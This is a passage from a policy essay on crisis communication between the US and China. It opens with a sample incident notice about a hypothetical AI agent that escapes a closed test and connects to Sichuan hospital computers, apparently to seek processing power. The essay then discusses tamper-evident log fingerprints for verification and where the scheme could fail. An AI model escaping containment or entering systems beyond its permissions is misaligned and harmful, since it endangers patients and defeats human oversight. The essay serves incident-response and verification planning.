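> This is our first notice of an unexplained AI incident, sent on Monday at 09:00 UTC. An AI agent operated by an American company left a closed test on Sunday, and since 00:50 UTC today it has connected to at least seven computers registered to hospitals in Sichuan. We attach the addresses of those computers and of the servers the agent used. The company says that nobody told the agent to enter the computers and thinks it was looking for processing power, but we have not confirmed this. We do not know whether the agent has harmed patients, how it left the test or whether other copies are still running. The company stopped every copy it could find at 07:30 UTC and is keeping its logs, and we are contacting the owners of the servers. Please confirm receipt, block the listed servers, keep the hospitals'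 logs and tell us what has happened there. The company can help inside the hospitals' networks but will not enter them without your consent. We will write again at 13:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new, and we will correct any mistakes in this notice.

Beijing already knows of nine hospitals, but the American figure of "at least seven" is still true. The notice also names an American company as the source, while Chinese investigators have traced the incident only to some rented servers. An attacker would be unlikely to volunteer that information. The promise of an update at a fixed time gives Chinese officials a reason to wait four hours before deciding on a response.

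The shared logs let Beijing check the company's account. The two governments could agree in advance that developers will record everything an agent does in a risky test and deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with a third party every hour. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the log, and it would be different if even one character of the log changed. Chinese investigators could confirm that nobody had rewritten the log since the incident, then compare its times and commands with the hospitals' records. NSCAI suggested a similar arrangement for weapons, in which foreign inspectors could spot-check records of their operation.

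Even a genuine log could not rule out a deliberate attack. An intelligence agency that wanted to attack the hospitals could ask the company, in an unrecorded conversation, to leave a weakness in the test's defences, and the log would still record an agent escaping on its own. Beijing might also refuse the comparison, because CNAS says China tends to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust has to come first.

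The procedure is most likely to fail at the beginning. The hypothetical company notices its agent after six hours, but OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. If the company had noticed nothing, Chinese officials would have had to send the first notice, describing the intruder and attaching the server addresses so that US officials could ask American firms to search for a match. That notice would have revealed what China had detected to the government it suspected.
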